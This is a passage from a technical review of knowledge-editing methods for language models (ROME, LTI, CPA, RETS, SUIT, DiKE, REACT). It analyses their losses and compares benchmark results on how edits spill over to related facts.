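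In the multi-step results, the score improved because the new object's probability dropped below the correct answer's. The correct answer's own probability fell slightly in all six comparisons, while the old answer's rose (from 3.7% to 6.4% with ROME on GPT-J). The results therefore give weaker support than they seem to for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reducing overfitting improves the model's performance on complex tasks.

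This bears on whether overfitting is the main reason edited models fail at such questions. If "Steve Jobs" had only been taking probability away from "Reed College", removing most of the probability of "Steve Jobs" should have made "Reed College" more probable. But LTI may also weaken the new fact, as the lower paraphrase scores suggest, and that could cancel the benefit. On same-subject questions, the correct answer did become more probable in all six cases. With ROME on GPT-J, its probability rose from 1.8% to 3.5%, about a third of the way back to the unedited model's 7.0%.

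### Which part of LTI does the work

When Zhang and colleagues removed the output constraint from ROME with LTI, most of its gain over ordinary ROME on EVOKE disappeared. Without the subject constraint, the method still beat ROME, though by less than the full version. They suggest that without the output constraint, the search again maximizes the new object's probability, which overwhelms the subject constraint.

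A simplified case with only two possible answers shows how the output constraint prevents this. Let $q$ be the new object's probability when the fact is in the prompt, and $x$ its probability after the edit. Ignoring the subject constraint and the random prefixes, the loss is lowest where

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{\alpha}{\beta x}$$

For ROME on GPT-J, $\alpha$ is 0.0625 and $\beta$ is 0.0325. If the unedited model gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of 50% when the prompt contains the fact, the best value of $x$ is about 90%. In ROME's own loss, the term for the new object keeps falling as $x$ approaches 100%.

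The output constraint therefore gives the search a finite confidence target, much as early stopping does. It doesn't directly constrain other relations, because it applies only to the edit prompt. This may be why a lower learning rate could beat MEMIT with LTI in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, since both limit how far the search pushes the vector.

The subject constraint ought to be more valuable, because the state at "Microsoft" affects the answer to every question about the company, but its target may be poor. When the prompt contains the sentence about Steve Jobs, the final token can take the name from that sentence. The state at the second "Microsoft" then doesn't need to contain the new fact, and imitating it would work against the edit. To test this, one could copy that state into the unedited model without the extra sentence and check whether the model still answers "Steve Jobs".

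The choice of layer for the subject constraint made little difference in ROME's results. LTI also beat a version of ROME that was given additional facts about the subject on every overfit task, and LTI doesn't need those facts. It does need a model that follows the prompt, because if the unedited model still answers Bill Gates when the prompt includes the sentence about Steve Jobs, LTI will imitate the wrong behaviour.

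### A route through the relation

*Causal Path Alignment* (CPA), by Liu and colleagues, is a two-phase method that removes the reward for the new object from the optimization of the value vector.

In the first phase, nothing changes at "Microsoft". CPA optimizes the hidden state $h_r$ at the last relation token, "by", in a layer above the edited one:

$$\mathcal{L}_1(h_r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P[\,o^*\mid h_r,\,x_j+p\,]+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(P[\,\cdot\mid h_r]\;\big\|\;P[\,\cdot\mid h_r^{o}]\big)$$

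Here $h_r^{o}$ is the original state at that token, and the KL penalty discourages the optimized state from changing the predictions more than necessary. The optimization produces an anchor, $h_r^*$, that makes the model output "Steve Jobs".

In the second phase, CPA searches for a vector $v$ at "Microsoft" that reproduces the anchor at "by":

$$\mathcal{L}_2(v)=\big\lVert F(v,p)-h_r^*\big\rVert$$

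$F(v,p)$ is the state the model computes at "by" when the edited layer outputs $v$. In GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B, the edit is at layer 6 and the anchor is at layer 11, so attention in the layers between them has to carry the information from "Microsoft" to "by". ROME's usual weight update then installs $v$.

Liu and colleagues derive the two losses from a joint probability:

$$\log P(o^*,h_r\mid v)=\log P(o^*\mid h_r,v)+\log P(h_r\mid v)$$

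They then assume that the new object depends on $v$ only through $h_r$, which turns the first term on the right into $\log P(o^*\mid h_r)$. CPA doesn't enforce this assumption. Above layer 11, "by" can still attend to "Microsoft", and the second loss doesn't limit the information "by" takes from that token.

The gain probably has a simpler explanation. Sending "Steve Jobs" to the last token through the later layers does not lower the loss in the second phase, so the search is not pushed to strengthen that route. The second loss also constrains the vector far more than ROME's does. In GPT-J it sets target values for 4,096 numbers, while the main term in ROME's loss only favors a high probability for one answer. Once the state at "by" matches the anchor, a stronger vector would only increase the loss. As with LTI, though, every text in the search expresses the edited relation, so any improvement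 on other relations is indirect.

On CounterFact_RS with Qwen2.5-7B, the same-subject score was 70.7% with ROME, 84.6% with LTI added and 92.2% with CPA added. CPA lowered efficacy from 99.8% to 96.2%. On GPT-2 XL, CPA raised ROME's same-subject score from 45.7% to 72.2%, with an efficacy of 98.7%.

CPA also works with other editors. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the same-subject score from 64.7% to 90.6% for MEMIT and from 65.0% to 88.9% for AlphaEdit, but efficacy dropped from 100% to 93.8% and 92.0%, respectively. Failed edits can't leak, so they may explain part of the 24 to 26 point gains, but not all of it, since at most 8% of the edits failed. Successful edits could also be weaker than before, which isn't something efficacy measures.

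EVOKE reports probabilities as well as scores. On what appears to be its same-subject test, judging by the close match with the original ROME figures for GPT-J, CPA raised ROME's score on Qwen2.5-7B from 42.6% to 76.2%. The average probability of the new object, which is the wrong answer on this test, fell from 16.6% to 0.8%, but the correct answer's probability also fell slightly, from 9.3% to 8.5%.

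### What CPA costs on paraphrases

The main comparison by Liu and colleagues omits paraphrases, a serious gap for a remedy that may weaken edits. A supplementary test includes them, using 1,500 edits to GPT-J on the question-answering dataset zsRE. ROME scored 99.9% on efficacy and 94.2% on paraphrases. With CPA, the scores were 87.1% and 71.0%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the question format. In "What is the citizenship of Lionel Messi?", the relation comes before the subject, so almost nothing after "Messi" can serve as a relation token. That explains why zsRE is a poor fit for CPA, but it doesn't show how well CPA handles paraphrases of ordinary statements.

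Another of their experiments also suggests a tradeoff there. They moved the anchor to different layers of GPT-J and tested 200 prompts. As the anchor moved deeper, the same-subject score first fell and then rose, while the paraphrase score did the opposite. They attribute this to a deep anchor fitting the particular relation words in the prompt, which is the original overfitting problem moved to a different token. The layers used in the main experiments are a compromise between the two scores.

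The extra computing time is a smaller drawback. An edit to Qwen2.5 took 20.1 seconds with CPA and 19.2 with LTI, compared with about 15 for ordinary ROME. CPA's peak memory use was the same as ROME's.

### Editing at the relation token

Using only CPA's first phase edits the model at "by", where the anchor already produces the new answer. When Liu and colleagues tested this, the edited models did well on other relations of the same subject, but the same-relation score fell to between 20% and 35%. This is the reverse of ROME's problem. The state at "by" is similar for every company in a sentence of this form, so an edit there tends to make the model name Steve Jobs as the founder of all of them.

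*RETS*, an earlier method from the same group, edits at the last relation token and adds constraints to limit the change to the right subject. These constraints worked unevenly in the CPA experiments. RETS had the best same-subject score on GPT-2 XL, 78.7%, but its score on Qwen2.5-7B was 52.9%, well below ordinary ROME's. Its same-relation score on Qwen2.5-7B was only 42.7%.

RETS also made the models' text worse. On GPT-J, its fluency score, which falls when text becomes repetitive, was 530.6, compared with 621.0 for ROME. But RETS had the best paraphrase score on zsRE, 96.2%.

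Moving the edit to another token changes which part of the fact the key can encode and which part the value has to account for. At "Microsoft", the key can identify the subject but usually contains no information about the relation. At "by", the key can in principle encode both, because attention has already brought in information from the subject, but the relation's words evidently dominate it.

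### A restricted direction

SUIT keeps the edit at the subject and restricts the vectors. It swaps between the unit vectors $w_1$ (new object) and $w_2$ (old object), which Park and colleagues describe as confining the change to a two-dimensional subspace critical for the edit.

The restriction is looser than that description suggests. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and $u=(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$, the formula for SUIT's new state simplifies to

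$$h+\delta'=h-2\,(u^{T}h)\,u$$

This is a mirror reflection of $h$. A reflection can turn $h$ into any other state of the same length if $u$ lies along the difference between the two. Because the search can choose $w_1$ and $w_2$ for each edit, it can reach every state of that length. SUIT therefore mainly restricts the length of the edited state, and the shift can be at most twice as long as $h$. In practice, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are only approximately perpendicular, because SUIT encourages this with a penalty but doesn't require it.

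Park and colleagues tested whether the plane of $w_1$ and $w_2$ matters by splitting ordinary shifts into a part inside the plane and a part outside it. The part inside had only 24% of the squared length, but adding it alone to the hidden state gave the new object a probability of 67%. This is good evidence that the plane contains efficient directions. But the part outside gave a probability of 59%, so quite different directions can also make the new object likely, as one would expect if many vectors fit the same edit.

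SUIT also changes the key. Park and colleagues collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and found the directions that account for most of their combined squared length. Many subjects share the leading directions, so SUIT removes from the key those that together account for up to 40% of the total in Llama-3 and 60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5. It then uses AlphaEdit's weight update.

They made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100 and required the model to generate the exact object. The table gives the results as percentages, including those for versions with only one of the two changes.

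| Version | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Same-relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| Restricted key only | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| Restricted shift only | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| SUIT (both) | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

The large improvement on the same-relation test comes from the restricted key, which alone does as well as the full method. This is plausible because the key determines how much of the shift other subjects receive. The restricted shift helps much less on this test, but it makes up for the paraphrase success that the restricted key loses. Neither change alone gives better paraphrase results than AlphaEdit.

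This advantage shrinks as edits accumulate. After 5,000 edits, SUIT scored 19.5% on the same-relation test and AlphaEdit scored 12.8%, but AlphaEdit was better on paraphrases (69.4% against SUIT's 58.2%).

These figures don't cover the edited subject's other relations. Park and colleagues tested those with 100 single edits from RippleEdits, and SUIT scored 50.0% on the same-subject measure, while AlphaEdit scored 59.7%. With so few edits, the difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't suggest that SUIT reduces same-subject overfitting. SUIT's restrictions on the vector don't distinguish the edited relation from the others.

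### Splitting the subject's representation

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) addresses edits that disturb other facts about the same subject. In its example, a model's representation of the United States mixes the identity of the president with that of the capital, so editing one can disturb the other. The method, DiKE, trains a network called the Knowledge Disentangler to separate them.

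The network receives representations of the subject and the relation and produces two vectors, one for the part of the subject's representation related to the target fact and one for the unrelated part. Three training objectives shape this split. One encourages the two vectors to capture different attributes of the subject, and the training uses representations of other subjects in the same batch as negative examples. DiKE then uses the separated representations to write the new fact into the weights while preserving the unrelated part.

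Unlike SUIT, DiKE takes the relation into account when choosing which part of the subject's representation to change, a choice that ROME's loss does not specify. DiKE should split the same representation differently for "president" than for "capital".

The split still has to match how later layers use it, and a network could separate two sets of attributes cleanly without meeting that requirement. When the relation follows the subject, a single output of the edited layer has to support both answers, so the approach depends on later layers getting the capital from the "unrelated" part.

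### Deciding at run time whether to edit

*REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the target value vector and the change to the model's weights. For each edit, it runs the model on 512 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they name the old or the new object, and derives a direction from the difference. At inference, it adds this direction to the model's hidden states in all layers, but only if a trained classifier classifies the text as relevant to the edit. The classifier can take the relation into account, which ROME's key generally can't.

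On EVOKE's same-subject test, REACT scored 98.2% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 88.6% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 21.4% and 30.1% for MEMIT. The new object's average probability on these questions was zero to the precision reported.

The other probabilities suggest that the gate is less selective than this implies. On the Llama model, the correct answer had an average probability of 30.0% with REACT and 56.1% with GRACE. GRACE's figure is probably close to the unedited model's, because GRACE stores edits outside the weights and produced the new answer on only 1% of CounterFact paraphrases. REACT's lower figure suggests that it still affects the answers to same-subject questions, though without producing the new object.

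REACT also takes much longer to set up. For each model, Zhong and colleagues needed 12 hours on an A100 GPU to train the classifier and another 40 to train the rest. They trained only on CounterFact and reused the trained system on EVOKE.

### Comparing methods on the same edits

These remedies cannot all be ranked together because their evaluations differ in models, scoring and number of edits. However, Liu and colleagues tested ROME, LTI, CPA and RETS on the same CounterFact_RS edits. The table gives their results in per cent, with GPT-J before the slash and Qwen2.5-7B after it.

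| Method | What it constrains | Same-subject score | Same-relation score | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One neutral prediction and the length of the shift | 52.8 / 70.7 | 79.3 / 82.2 | 100.0 / 99.8 |
| ROME with LTI | The subject's state and the output on the edit prompt | 82.5 / 84.6 | 80.7 / 83.7 | 99.8 / 99.5 |
| ROME with CPA | The state at the last relation token | 83.5 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 84.0 | 99.6 / 96.2 |
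| RETS | The effect on other subjects of an edit at the relation token | 81.5 / 52.9 | 61.4 / 42.7 | 100.0 / 99.5 |

On GPT-J, LTI achieves nearly all of CPA's gain. On Qwen2.5-7B, it achieves about two thirds of the gain but loses much less efficacy than CPA. Neither method worsens the same-relation score, so both avoid RETS's problem of reducing one kind of overfitting while increasing the other.

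CounterFact_RS is a much easier test than EVOKE, so scores above 80% on it don't mean the problem is nearly solved on GPT-J. On EVOKE's same-subject questions, GPT-J scored 32.5% with LTI and 37.3% with CPA, compared with about 80% for the unedited model.
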